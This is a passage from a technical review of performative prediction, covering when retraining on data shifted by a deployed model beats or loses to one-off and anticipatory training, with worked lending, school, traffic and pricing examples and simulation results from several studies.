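s² > b(1 − b)²/(2 − b)

The values of m and σ make no difference. The next table gives the smallest s at which converged retraining loses.

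| b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest s | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The threshold for s is at most about 0.30. If each unit of forecast moves the average and the standard deviation by the same amount, retraining loses once b passes 0.29. At that point ρ is about 0.34, below both the convergence threshold of 1 and the convexity threshold of ½.

If b is negative, converged retraining always does better than one-off training. The stable forecast is then closer to zero than m, so it adds less spread, and it also matches the average.

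Between clear wins and clear losses, the result depends on when the developer stops. These are the risks for m = 1 and b = 0.5:

| s | One-off | Retrained once | Retrained twice | Converged | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.145 | 0.076 | 0.069 | 0.080 | 0.069 |
| 0.35 | 0.186 | 0.169 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.164 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.391 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

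At s = 0.35, the first retraining improves the model, but the second leaves it worse than it was at the start, because the forecasts move past the optimum of 1.34 toward 2. Kabra and Patel show for a closely related model that a penalty on large forecasts can move the stable point to the optimum, but choosing the right penalty requires knowing how the average and spread of the data respond to the forecasts.

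### When to expect the reversal

Retraining is likely to settle on a poor model when following the shift also makes outcomes harder to predict. Each update removes some error in the predicted average, but the total loss rises if the added randomness increases it by more than the correction reduces it. A lender might see this if higher interest rates pushed some borrowers into default and barely affected others, making default rates vary more between branches.

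Yes-or-no outcomes are hardest to predict when their probability is near 50%, so the reversal can occur there without any separate effect on spread. So far the bank has forecast default rates for whole branches. Suppose it instead scores the same forecast p against each borrower's outcome y, using the loss (y − p)², while defaults respond to the forecast as before. As in the coin model, the performative risk is the variance plus the squared error.

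| Model | Forecast | Default rate | Variance | Squared error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 6% | 8.4% | 0.0769 | 0.0006 | 0.0775 |
| Retrained once | 8.4% | 9.36% | 0.0848 | 0.0001 | 0.0849 |
| Converged | 10% | 10% | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |

Retraining makes the forecast exactly right but raises the loss by 16%, because the more accurate forecast leads to more defaults. Logistic loss is also higher for converged retraining (0.325) than for one-off training (0.293).

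Self-defeating feedback can have the same result. In the schools example, extra help lowers a 6% dropout rate by 0.4 points for each point of forecast risk. One-off training overestimates the risk, so pupils get more help and only 3.6% drop out. Retraining corrects the forecast, the schools cut back their help, and the dropout rate settles at 4.29%. The performative risk rises from 0.035 to 0.041.

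More generally, suppose the event has probability c without a forecast and c + ap after a forecast of p, with a between −1 and 1. Under squared loss, converged retraining loses to one-off training when

c < (1 − a)/(3 − 2a)

The cut-off is 27% for the bank's response and 37% for the school's. It approaches one third as a approaches zero, so for events rarer than that, retraining can do worse than one-off training even under very weak feedback, although the difference in risk is then tiny. The result assumes that the old data come from a time when nobody acted on forecasts. In the biased coin model, by contrast, self-fulfilling feedback moved probabilities away from 50%, so retraining made outcomes easier to predict and did better than one-off training.

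The one-off model has lower performative risk in these comparisons because it causes fewer defaults or dropouts, even though its forecasts are less accurate. A bank that uses forecasts to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans may still prefer the retrained model, because its forecast matches the default rate.

### Right order, wrong scale

Some uses need only a ranking, and there a stable model can be good enough even if its forecasts are inflated. Hardt considers a video platform where watch time depends partly on quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. If the average watch time is αf*(x) + βh(x), where f* is the quality of video x and h is the deployed prediction, the stable prediction is

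αf*(x)/(1 − β)

When β = 0.5, retraining settles on predictions of 8 and 12 minutes for videos that people would watch for 4 and 6 minutes without promotion. Both predictions are double the watch times without promotion, but they rank the videos correctly. Hardt proves that retraining with a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions recovers this ranking even when β is above 1.

The videos' ranking can change if promotion affects some of them more than others. Suppose β is 0.6 for the 4-minute video and 0.2 for the 6-minute one. The stable predictions are 4/0.4 = 10 minutes and 6/0.8 = 7.5 minutes, so retraining ranks the 4-minute video first. One-off training on watch times from before the platform promoted anything would have ranked them correctly.

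## Training against the shift before it happens

When the bank scored individual borrowers, retraining raised its forecast from 6% to 10% and its loss from 0.0775 to 0.09. The slope of the performative risk explains why. It has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) + average of ℓ(z; θ)·∇log p_θ(z)

Here ∇ means the slope in the parameters, p_θ(z) is the probability of data point z under model θ, and both averages are over D(θ). The first average is the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed. The second is the effect of the model on the data. It weights each data point's loss by how quickly that point becomes more or less common as θ changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these the learning term and the steering term. Miller and colleagues point out that retraining essentially ignores the steering term. It stops wherever the learning term is zero.

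For the bank, a forecast p leads to a default rate of 0.06 + 0.4p, and the loss is (y − p)². At the stable forecast of 10%, the learning term is zero. The steering term is 0.4 × (0.9² − 0.1²) = 0.32, because each extra point of forecast adds 0.4 points to the default rate, and the loss is 0.8 higher on a default than on a repayment. The full slope of the risk is 0.28 + 0.4p, which is positive at every forecast, so the performative optimum is a forecast of 0%, with a risk of 0.06.

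Data collected under the current model are enough to estimate the learning term. The steering term also depends on how the data would change under other models, and the methods below differ in how they estimate this change.

### Searching with deployments alone

Derivative-free search needs no model of the response. The developer deploys models slightly to either side of the current one, compares their losses, and moves towards the lower. If the bank currently forecasts 10%, forecasts of 9% and 11% have risks of 0.0868 and 0.0932. Dividing the difference by the gap of 0.02 gives a slope of 0.32. For a model with d parameters, Miller and colleagues describe a version that picks a random direction u of length 1, deploys θ + δu for some small δ, and uses (d/δ) × loss × u as a noisy estimate of the slope with respect to all d parameters.

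The drawback is that this takes a lot of data. Losses vary so much between borrowers that the bank would need about 280,000 borrowers under each forecast to estimate the slope with a standard error of 10%. Using forecasts of 5% and 15% would reduce that to about 11,000, but many borrowers would then face a forecast far from the one the bank is using. In general, getting within Δ of the lowest performative risk takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this guarantee also requires the performative risk to be convex.

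### Estimating the response first

Miller and colleagues' own method needs far less data, but it assumes that the model shifts the data in proportion to its parameters:

z = z₀ + μθ

Here z₀ is the data point as it would be without the model, and μ is an unknown matrix. The method has two stages, one for estimating μ and one for choosing the model:

1. Draw n models at random from a normal distribution, deploy each one, and observe one data point from each. Estimate μ by least squares, regressing the data on the parameters. Then deploy the model whose parameters are all zero and collect n data points, which are samples of z₀.
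2. Choose the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z₀ + μ̂θ; θ), where μ̂ is the estimate of μ.

The second stage needs no deployments, because adding μ̂θ to the stored samples simulates the data that any candidate θ would produce. When the data and the model have similar numbers of dimensions, the method needs on the order of d/Δ samples. With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, this is 1,000 samples, ignoring constants, compared with a million for derivative-free search. The method needs fewer samples because the error in μ̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and, near the optimum, the excess risk is proportional to the square of that error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

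The method requires the developer to deploy bad models deliberately for a period. In the forecasting problem with average outcome m + εθ, where m = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the method with n = 100 ends with an expected excess risk of about 0.025. This is better than one-off training (0.126 with the same 200 observations) and slightly better than retraining once (0.033). But the random forecasts have an average excess risk of 0.625 while they are in use, and the zero forecast has 0.5. Compared with using the one-off forecast throughout, the experiment adds about 88 units of loss. The better forecast then reduces loss by 0.1 per observation, so the developer breaks even after roughly 900 further observations. A bank would also have to justify to its customers the use of random models in lending decisions.

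### Knowing how each data point moves

Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, rewrite the steering term so that the developer doesn't need the probability of each data point. They treat each observed point as an original point u that the model has moved, z = φ(u; θ). The steering term is then the average of

(how fast z moves as θ changes) × (how fast the loss changes as z moves)

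This is called the push-forward model. If the movement is a shift, z = u + Πθ, the steering term is Π (transposed when it is a matrix) times the average gradient of the loss with respect to the data. The developer has to know Π, but not the distribution of u.

A pricing problem from Zachary Izzo and colleagues illustrates both terms. Suppose demand is 100 − 2θ units at price θ, and the loss is minus the revenue. At a price of 10, demand is 80. The learning term is −80, since each extra unit of price would bring in 80 if demand stayed the same, and the steering term is 2 × 10 = 20. The total is −60, so raising the price would reduce the loss. The terms cancel at a price of 25, where revenue is 1,250. Retraining treats demand as fixed, so it always chooses the highest price allowed. With a cap of 40, it settles on 40, where revenue is 800.

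The usual alternative, the score-function method, estimates the steering term from the formula with log p_θ(z). It requires a full formula for the distribution, and its estimates are noisier. Cyffers and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data and squared loss, its variance at the stable point is 42 times the other method's in ten dimensions and 2,652 times in a hundred. Subtracting the best constant from the loss reduces these ratios to 6 and 51.

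When Π is unknown, the procedure starts with an estimate of zero, so the first update is an ordinary gradient step. After each deployment, it updates the estimate by regressing the observed data on all the models deployed so far. About d deployments are enough to begin with, though nobody has proved that the procedure converges.

Knowing the direction of the shift can also guarantee that the optimum can be found. Suppose a lender uses a linear score, and only people who would default alter their features to raise it. They raise a feature with weight θ by πθ, which raises their score by πθ². Cyffers and colleagues prove that the performative risk is then convex for squared, logistic and similar losses, however large π is. This result requires the shift to make the two groups harder to separate. A shift in the opposite direction can make the risk non-convex even when the shift is small. Because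 doubling a weight quadruples the gain from gaming it, the performative optimum uses smaller weights when people respond more strongly.

### Training on old data with a known response

Kirev and colleagues' performative empirical risk needs no new deployments at all, but the developer must already know the response. Label outcomes and predictions 1 or −1, and let p be a person's original chance of outcome 1. The response rule has four constants:

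- after a prediction of 1, the chance becomes a₁p + a₂
- after a prediction of −1, the chance becomes a₃p + a₄

A prediction of 1 is wrong with probability 1 − a₂ − a₁p, and a prediction of −1 is wrong with probability a₃p + a₄. Averaging over everyone gives the performative risk of a classifier h:

PR(h) = (1 − a₂)·P(h = 1) − a₁·P(Y = 1, h = 1) + a₃·P(Y = 1, h = −1) + a₄·P(h = −1)

Every probability on the right refers to the data from before deployment, so the developer can replace it with a frequency in the old sample. The result is correct on average and amounts to a table of losses for the old records. In the traffic example in the last column, a forecast of heavy traffic (outcome 1) halves the chance of heavy traffic, and a forecast of light traffic raises that chance from p to 0.8p + 0.2.

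| Old outcome | Prediction | Cost | No feedback | Placebo, a = 0.2 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − a₁ − a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | a₃ + a₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 − a₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | a₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose that in 100 old records a traffic classifier has 30 correct forecasts of heavy traffic, 10 false alarms, 10 misses and 50 correct forecasts of light traffic, an error rate of 20%. After deployment, drivers act on the forecasts, which is estimated to make half of the correct heavy forecasts and a fifth of the correct light forecasts wrong. The estimated error rate is then (30 × 0.5 + 10 + 10 + 50 × 0.2)/100 = 45%. The choice of classifier depends only on how much more expected error a wrong forecast adds than a correct one, which is 0.5 for a miss and 0.8 for a false alarm. The developer can therefore use ordinary software with those weights, and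 should forecast heavy traffic only when p, its probability in the old data, is above 0.8/1.3, or about 62%.

Kirev and colleagues prove that if a class of classifiers is learnable in the ordinary sense, it remains learnable under any known response of this form. To extend the method to responses that also change people's features, they weight each old record by how much more common such cases will become. This works only if the old data include every kind of case that deployment can produce. If some cases become up to M times as common, the limit on sampling error grows in proportion to M.

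### What a wrong response model costs

Old data cannot show how drivers will respond to a new model's forecasts. Suppose every street has a 50% chance of heavy traffic. A forecast of light traffic raises that chance to 70%, so the forecast is wrong 70% of the time. A forecast of heavy traffic multiplies the original 50% chance by a factor that the developer knows only to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. This forecast is wrong 75% of the time if the factor is 0.5, and 65% of the time if it is 0.7. The better forecast therefore depends on the factor, but the old records would be the same either way. Whatever rule the developer follows, for at least one of these two values it will choose the worse forecast at least half the time, and each such choice raises the chance of error by 5 percentage points.

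The uncertain range here has width w = 0.2, and the excess risk is w/4. Kirev and colleagues use this argument to prove the general result that if the possible ranges of the four constants have total width w, the excess risk can be at least w/4 with probability at least one half, no matter how much old data the developer has. They also prove that with unlimited data and each constant set to the middle of its range, the excess risk is at most w.

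The lower limit applies to every method that uses only old data, including one-off training. Not knowing the response is therefore no reason to prefer one-off training, which in effect assumes that the response is exactly zero. But anticipatory training is certain to do better only if the excess risk of one-off training is above w, which can be hard to satisfy. In the placebo model with a = 0.2 and patients spread evenly, one-off training makes only 0.28 percentage points more errors than the optimum. If the developer knew only that a was between 0.15 and 0.25, w would be 0.2, because a enters two of the constants, and the guarantee would be of no use.

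Direct calculation gives a more encouraging result for that placebo example, where anticipatory training beats one-off training for any estimate of a between 0 and 0.36. The forecasting problem with average outcome m + εθ leaves a similar margin for error. A developer who believes the feedback is ε̂ deploys θ = m/(1 − ε̂) and misses the average by m(ε − ε̂)/(1 − ε̂). The next table shows which estimates are good enough.

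| True ε | Estimates that beat one-off training | Estimates that beat retraining once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.89 | 0.44 to 0.88 |
| −0.4 | −1.33 to 0 | −0.67 to −0.21 |

Any underestimate of ε with the right sign beats one-off training. An overestimate can do worse, and under weak self-fulfilling feedback it does so once it reaches about twice the true value, so a cautious developer should guess low. An estimate with the wrong sign always does worse. If the bank believed ε was −0.4 instead of 0.4, it would forecast 4.3% and its excess risk would be 5.9, about twice that of one-off training. To beat even one retraining, the estimate must be much more accurate, particularly when feedback is weak. At ε = 0.1 it has to be within about 10% of the truth, so a developer who can retrain cheaply has little reason to model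 the response.

The assumed response can be wrong in form as well as in size. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) analyses methods that fit a response model and then optimise as if it were correct. It splits the upper bound on their excess risk into a statistical error, which shrinks with more data, and a misspecification error, which doesn't. With a realistic amount of data, even a misspecified model can give lower excess risk than derivative-free search, because the search's statistical error shrinks slowly.

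*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an upper limit on the distance between the true optimum and the forecast recommended by a wrong model of how outcomes respond. Its example fits a straight line to a curved response, using trial forecasts between −1 and 1. Suppose the true average outcome is 0.3 + 0.4θ + 0.1θ², where θ is the forecast, and the developer knows the 0.3 and correctly estimates the slope as 0.4 but leaves out the curve. The recommended forecast of 0.5 misses the average by 0.025, compared with 0.129 for the one-off forecast of 0.3, which removes 96% of the one-off forecast's excess risk.

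Outside the range of the trials, the same straight line can lead to a worse forecast than one-off training. If the constant were 3 instead of 0.3, the model would give a forecast of 5, which misses by 2.5. One-off training would give a forecast of 3, which misses by 2.1.

### Penalties as a partial correction

A penalty on large parameters is much easier to apply than any of these methods, since it requires no model of the response. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when a suitable small penalty makes retraining settle, the resulting model's excess risk is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε), provided ε is small and the permitted models lie within a bounded range. Cutting ε from 0.04 to 0.01 only about halves this limit.

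Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2026), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, ask how large the penalty should be. They study linear regression in which deployment changes the true coefficient of each feature. With one standardised feature, an original coefficient θ* becomes θ* + bθ, where b is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with a penalty of ½λθ² settles at

θ*/(1 + λ − b)

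The best penalty in their analysis is λ = b, which cancels the feedback and returns the original coefficient. With several uncorrelated features, the best penalty is, to a first approximation, the average of their feedback strengths, and some error remains because a single penalty can't cancel unequal effects. If b is 0.1 for one feature and 0.3 for another, a penalty of 0.2 leaves the first coefficient 9% too small and the second 11% too large. Without the penalty, they would be 11% and 43% too large.

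Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli judge which model is best mainly by scoring each one on data as they would be if no model had been deployed, partly to avoid rewarding models that make people more predictable. By that standard, one-off training with plenty of old data is already perfect, and the penalty brings retraining back to the same result. Performative risk can favour a different penalty. In the biased coin model, a penalty of λθ² makes retraining settle at m/(1 + λ − ε), while the performative optimum is m/(1 − 2ε). The two are equal when λ = −ε, so under self-fulfilling feedback the coin forecaster should reward large parameters to minimise performative risk. Restoring the original slope would instead take λ = +ε.

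The case for a positive penalty is stronger when data are scarce. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli find that when there are fewer observations than parameters, the best penalty grows as self-reinforcing feedback gets stronger, even when they score the model on the data it produces. When they score it on the original data, the best penalty grows with feedback only if the outcomes contain little noise, and shrinks if they contain a lot.

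Their experiments add simulated feedback to two real datasets, one with 20,640 entries on house prices and one with 20,427 law students, whose grades the model predicts. With 4,000 records a round, the best penalty rose in proportion to the feedback on both datasets, and the lowest achievable risk rose too. With only 100 law students a round, both the best penalty and the lowest achievable risk fell as feedback strengthened, as the theory predicts for noisy data. They also trained a neural network on credit records in which rejected applicants could copy features from someone else. Stronger feedback again required a larger penalty, which prevented much of the drop in accuracy. These tests cover several models and kinds of penalty, but the researchers chose the form of the feedback in all of them.

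A heavy penalty can also remove good solutions, as Anagnostides and colleagues warned. Take the loss −θz + ½θ² with z = 1.2θ and models between −1 and 1. The performative risk is −0.7θ², so the best models are −1 and 1. Both are stable, and retraining from any other starting point except 0 reaches one of them. Adding a penalty of ¼θ² lowers ρ from 1.2 to 0.8, which guarantees convergence, but to 0, the model with the highest risk.

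### Steering people towards predictable outcomes

A developer who minimises performative risk has an incentive to make people easier to predict, whether or not that is good for them. Tsoy and colleagues worked out when this enlarges the shift. The next table applies their model to an event with a 60% underlying chance, when a share |α| = 0.4 of the average follows the forecast or its opposite.

| Feedback | Method | Forecast | Resulting chance |
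|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling | One-off or retrained | 60% | 60% |
| Self-fulfilling | Anticipatory | 80% | 68% |
| Self-defeating | One-off | 60% | 52% |
| Self-defeating | Converged retraining | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Self-defeating | Anticipatory | 53.3% | 54.7% |

Under self-fulfilling feedback, anticipatory training exaggerates the forecast and moves the outcome by 8 points, while the other methods leave the outcome unchanged. Under self-defeating feedback, anticipatory training moves the outcome least. The concern therefore applies mainly to self-fulfilling predictions.

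Tsoy and colleagues give the example of a drug that works better when patients believe in it. If 40% of patients would recover without any exaggeration, the forecast with the lowest performative risk is 20%. That forecast lowers patients' confidence, so only 32% recover, but their outcomes are easier to predict. A forecaster can steer outcomes this way without knowing in advance how outcomes respond to forecasts. In one simulation, their algorithm issued forecasts of 0% or 100% at random for four rounds, estimated the response from the results, and soon reached the forecasts that the theory predicts.

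*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes the tension between accuracy and steering as a recurring theme. It recommends governance for all high-impact uses, including credit scoring and bail decisions, no matter how weak their feedback is.

Retraining can also steer people, even when nobody intends it. The bank's retrained model raised defaults from 6% to 10%, while the anticipatory forecast of 0% would have kept them at 6%. Miller and colleagues respond to the objection by adding the harm to the loss. A lender that wants few defaults can add a penalty for each one. If the performative risk was convex under their conditions for location-scale families, it stays convex after adding any convex penalty that depends only on the data. Retraining treats the data as fixed, so such a penalty is the same for every candidate model and doesn't move the stable points.

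In the drug example, suppose the developer adds a penalty c to the loss for every patient who doesn't recover. With c = 0.2, the best forecast is 40%, and 40% recover. With c = 0.8, the best forecast is 100%, and 64% recover. The larger penalty makes the forecast too optimistic, where before it was harmfully pessimistic, and doctors would be promising recovery to patients even though more than a third of them will stay ill. Requiring accurate forecasts would prevent this, but the only accurate forecast is 40%, so the extra recoveries would be lost too.

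## Simulations on credit and income data

Comparing the three training methods directly would require records of how one population responds to many different models. Cyffers and colleagues acknowledge that such datasets are lacking, so researchers construct them. They treat the features and outcomes in real records as the data from before deployment, invent a rule for how people respond to a model, and vary a number that sets the strength of the response.

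In some of these simulations applicants change their features, and in others the prediction changes the outcome. Whether retraining works depends on which of these happens, as well as on the strength of the feedback.

### Applicants who alter their features

Perdomo and colleagues built a credit simulator that several later studies reuse. It contains 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring competition, and 45% of the borrowers in it defaulted. A logistic regression predicts default from ten features. Applicants can alter three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold.

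Each applicant wants a low risk score, but changing a feature carries a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The applicant's best response is to move each alterable feature by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowers the score. Features are measured in standard deviations, so a feature with a weight of 0.1 moves by 0.001 standard deviations at ε = 0.01 and by 8 at ε = 80. These changes don't affect the applicant's actual chance of default.

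Retraining settled within a few rounds at small values of ε and diverged at large ones. Only one of the values tested, ε = 0.01, met the theoretical condition for convergence, which fails above about ε = 0.02 with the penalty that Perdomo and colleagues used. The convergence guarantee covers only very slight gaming, because the penalty also keeps the model's weights small, and at ε = 0.01 an applicant's features can move by at most about 0.05 standard deviations in total.

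Training also converged at some values of ε above the guaranteed range. The clearest evidence comes from a second experiment, which updated the model by a single gradient step per deployment instead of retraining it fully. The theorem for that method requires ε to be below about 0.005. None of the tested values met this condition, but the method still converged at the small values and diverged at the large ones.

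Perdomo and colleagues plotted the risk before and after each deployment at ε = 80. Retraining starts from the model that fits the original records best, so the first value after deployment is the performative risk of one-off training. The later values after deployment are the performative risks of the retrained models. The values just before deployment are decoupled risks, so they don't belong in a comparison of one-off training with retraining.

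One-off training can perform badly at this strength. Suppose the three alterable features each have a weight of 0.1. Every applicant's score then falls by 80 × 3 × 0.1² = 2.4, which lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 8%. For applicants who actually default half the time, the average logistic loss rises from 0.69 to 1.29.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a version with only two features so they could plot the whole risk surface and mark the one-off model and the performative optimum on it. Retraining ended close to the optimum when ε was small but oscillated when ε was large.

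### Shifts that an intercept can absorb

Every applicant in this simulator moves by the same amount, including those who will repay. In the example above, all scores fall by 2.4. If the model can freely change its intercept, the constant added to every score, retraining will raise the intercept by 2.4 and leave the other weights unchanged. The next deployment therefore produces the same shift, and further retraining changes nothing.

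This works at any ε, and the resulting model is also the performative optimum, because it predicts as well as the best model did before anyone responded. Exact retraining can therefore fail in this simulator only if something restricts the intercept. Perdomo and colleagues' objective restricts it by penalising all the parameters. Cyffers and colleagues note more generally that a shift affecting both classes equally creates no performative effect if the classifier is flexible enough.

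The same issue affects Miller and colleagues' synthetic regression test, which has 20 features. Deploying a model with coefficients θ adds the same amount, μ·θ, to every outcome, where μ is a fixed vector of length ε. The features average zero and the model has no intercept, so adding a constant to the outcomes doesn't change the best coefficients. Exact retraining therefore returns the one-off model at every feedback strength, and neither method accounts for the shift.

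This shift adds an average of ½ε² to the risk of both methods across the random problems that Miller and colleagues generated. At their weak setting, ε = 0.01, it adds 0.00005, while noise in the outcomes adds 0.005. At their strong setting, ε = 100, it adds 5,000, while the performative optimum has an average risk of at most 0.01. If the model had included an intercept, a single retraining could have removed the whole shift.

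### Very weak and very strong feedback

Miller and colleagues ran each method 50 times on this regression problem and on the credit simulator. For retraining, they used two forms of stochastic gradient descent. The greedy form deploys a new model after each update, while the lazy form collects more and more data between updates. They compared these with derivative-free search and their own two-stage method, which estimates the response first.

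On the regression problem, both retraining methods came close to the optimum when feedback was weak and made no progress when it was strong. The two-stage method converged quickly at both strengths. Derivative-free search also beat retraining under strong feedback, but it was much slower than under weak feedback.

On the credit data at ε = 100, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than under weak feedback. The retraining methods stopped improving significantly after about 10,000 samples. Derivative-free search never reached a useful accuracy, despite extensive tuning.

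The result at ε = 0.0001 is harder to interpret. Both anticipatory methods were significantly more accurate than retraining, which Miller and colleagues took as evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones even under weak feedback. But their models' parameters had a total length of at most 10, so no applicant's features could move by more than 0.001 standard deviations. By the limit derived earlier, (L_zε)²/(2γ), the excess risk of the stable model is at most

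(10 × 0.0001)²/(2 × 0.002) = 0.00025

A difference this small is unlikely to explain a clear gap in accuracy. More likely, stochastic gradient descent had not yet reached the stable model. The two-stage method solves its final problem almost exactly, and at this strength that problem is nearly the same as ordinary one-off training.

### When only one group moves

An intercept can't absorb the shift if only some people respond to the model. Cyffers and colleagues simulated this case with two normally distributed groups. The favoured group stays centred on (0, 0). The other group's centre starts at (−1, −1) and moves in the direction that raises its scores, by 0.1γ times the first weight and 0.9γ times the second, where γ is the strength of the response. They report that full retraining diverged unless the effect was negligible, and they plotted its results separately to keep the differences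 between the other methods visible.

The divergence is easy to reproduce on paper for a model with a free intercept. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. For groups like these, the best logistic weight on a feature is the distance between the two averages divided by the variance, 0.25. Retraining therefore changes the second weight, w, to

(1 − 0.9γw)/0.25 = 4 − 3.6γw

Each round of retraining multiplies the difference between the weight and its stable value by −3.6γ, so retraining diverges once γ is above about 0.28. At γ = 0.5, the first weight is 4, and the responding group moves from −1 to 0.8, passing the favoured group at 0. Retraining therefore reverses the sign of the weight, which becomes −3.2. The group then moves to −2.44, and the next weight is 9.76.

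Smaller updates reduce the overshoot. At γ = 1, this example would converge if each update moved the weight less than 43% of the way to its retrained value. For this reason, Cyffers and colleagues used gradient steps instead of full retraining in their main comparison. All of their methods performed alike without feedback. With feedback, anticipatory training did better, and gradient steps with a penalty on large weights fell in between.

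Their test on real data used house prices, classed as high or low. A seller who wants a high valuation can alter three features, for example by advertising another room as a bedroom. Over 20 runs, the advantage of anticipatory training over repeated gradient steps grew as sellers responded more strongly. They tested full retraining only on the synthetic groups, so the results do not show whether it would also have diverged on the house-price data.

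### Predictions that change outcomes

Kirev and colleagues left people's features alone and changed their outcomes instead. They compared one-off training with anticipatory training on three datasets, with ten runs at each strength:

| Data | Outcome 1 | Model | Chance of outcome 1 after predicting 1 | After predicting −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic cases | Illness progresses | Linear | (1 − a)p + a | p |
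| Credit records, balanced | Borrower defaults | One hidden layer | ap + 1 − √a | a³p + 1 − a² |
| California census records, 2018, balanced | Income above $50,000 | Two hidden layers | ap + 1 − a | a²p + 1 − a² |

The census records come from Folktables, a collection of American survey data for machine learning. In all three rules, p is a person's original chance of outcome 1. For the real data, Kirev and colleagues estimated p with a random forest, so the outcomes after deployment also come from a model.

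On the synthetic data, feedback increases from none at a = 0 to full strength at a = 1. The scale is reversed for the credit and income data. One-off and anticipatory training performed similarly on all three datasets when feedback was weak. As feedback strengthened, anticipatory training outperformed one-off training, and its accuracy approached 100% when feedback was strongest. Five further response rules gave the same general pattern.

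That accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because predicting the same outcome for everybody can also be very accurate. The synthetic data follow the placebo rule, under which predicting progression for everybody is always right at a = 1. At a = 0, everybody in the credit data defaults and everybody in the income data earns more than $50,000, whatever the model predicts. Predicting these outcomes for everybody is the best policy once a is below about 0.52 on the credit data and 0.62 on the income data.

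Kirev and colleagues didn't run retraining across these strengths, but their credit rule is simple enough to apply by hand. Suppose half of all borrowers have an original default risk of 25% and the other half 75%, and the classifier can predict each half separately. The table gives the accuracy of each method after deployment.

| a | One-off training | Retraining | Anticipatory training |
|---|---|---|---|
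| 1 (no feedback) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 0.75 | 57.7% | alternates between 57.7% and 50.9% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 44.3% | alternates between 44.3% and 54.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 37.3% | 62.5% after one round | 62.5% |
| 0 (full strength) | 50% | 100% after one round | 100% |

Retraining fails to settle only when a is between about 0.34 and 0.79. At a = 0.5, for example, predicting that the low-risk half will repay raises their default rate to 78%, so the retrained model predicts default. Their default rate then drops to 42%, and the next model predicts repayment again.

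Under weaker feedback, most of these borrowers repay when the model predicts repayment, so retraining has nothing to correct. Most of them default under stronger feedback, whatever the model predicts. Deployment then acts like a one-time change in the data, and a single retraining can correct for it. At full feedback strength in this example, retraining does as well as anticipatory training, and one-off training does 50 percentage points worse.

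### Two retraining runs, one of which oscillates

Kirev and colleagues tested retraining on the credit data at two other settings. Because they had only the original records, they kept the features fixed and drew new outcomes from the response rule each round.

In the first run, a prediction of default changed a borrower's risk of default from p to 0.1p + 0.8, and a prediction of repayment changed it to 0.2p + 0.3. Retraining reached the same classifier as anticipatory training. That classifier should predict default for every borrower, because a prediction of default is wrong at most 20% of the time and a prediction of repayment is wrong at least 30% of the time.

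This success probably depended on the network's imprecision. Borrowers predicted to default do so 80% to 90% of the time, and the others at most half the time, so a classifier that treated each borrower separately would repeat its previous predictions and stay at the one-off solution. A small network blurs the boundary between the two groups. Near an original risk of 50%, it averages default rates of 85% on one side and 40% on the other, which gives about 62%. It therefore predicts default slightly beyond the old boundary, and the boundary moves outwards each round until the network predicts default for everybody.

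In the second run, the four constants were 0.8, 0, 0.48 and 0.52, and retraining oscillated between two classifiers. The response rule explains why:

- after a prediction of default, the risk becomes 0.8p
- after a prediction of repayment, it becomes 0.48p + 0.52

The second value is always above one half, so retraining changes every prediction of repayment to default. The first value is above one half only if p is above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Borrowers above that level keep their prediction of default, and predictions for borrowers below it switch each round.

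For example, a borrower with p = 0.4 has a 32% chance of default if the model predicts default and a 71% chance if it predicts repayment. Both predictions are usually wrong, as in the school example where extra help always worked. No classifier can be stable for these borrowers, but predicting default has a lower error rate when p is above 0.375, and predicting repayment has a lower one when p is below it. Anticipatory training can aim for that cut-off without retraining.

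Oscillating raises the average error more for some borrowers than for others. At p = 0.4, the two error rates are 68% and 71%, so oscillating between them gives an average less than 2 percentage points above the lower rate. At p = 0.1, the rates are 92% and 57%, and the average is nearly 18 points above the lower rate.

### When the lender sees only accepted applicants

These simulations all let the developer see everyone's outcome, but a real lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied retraining under this restriction in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*.

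They first show that seeing outcomes only for accepted applicants can mislead retraining even without feedback. Suppose every applicant would repay, and a feature x equals −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model gives each applicant a score of θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts applicants who score zero or more. On complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, because a positive θ would give most applicants a negative score. But after a lender deploys any positive θ, it sees outcomes only for applicants with x = 1. All of them repay, so retraining raises θ to B, the permitted value farthest from the correct one.

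Their main experiment simulates 100,000 loan applicants over 400 rounds, with credit scores and repayment rates based on American FICO data. The lender accepts applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 50%. Each person's credit score, on a scale that starts from 0 to 100, then changes by

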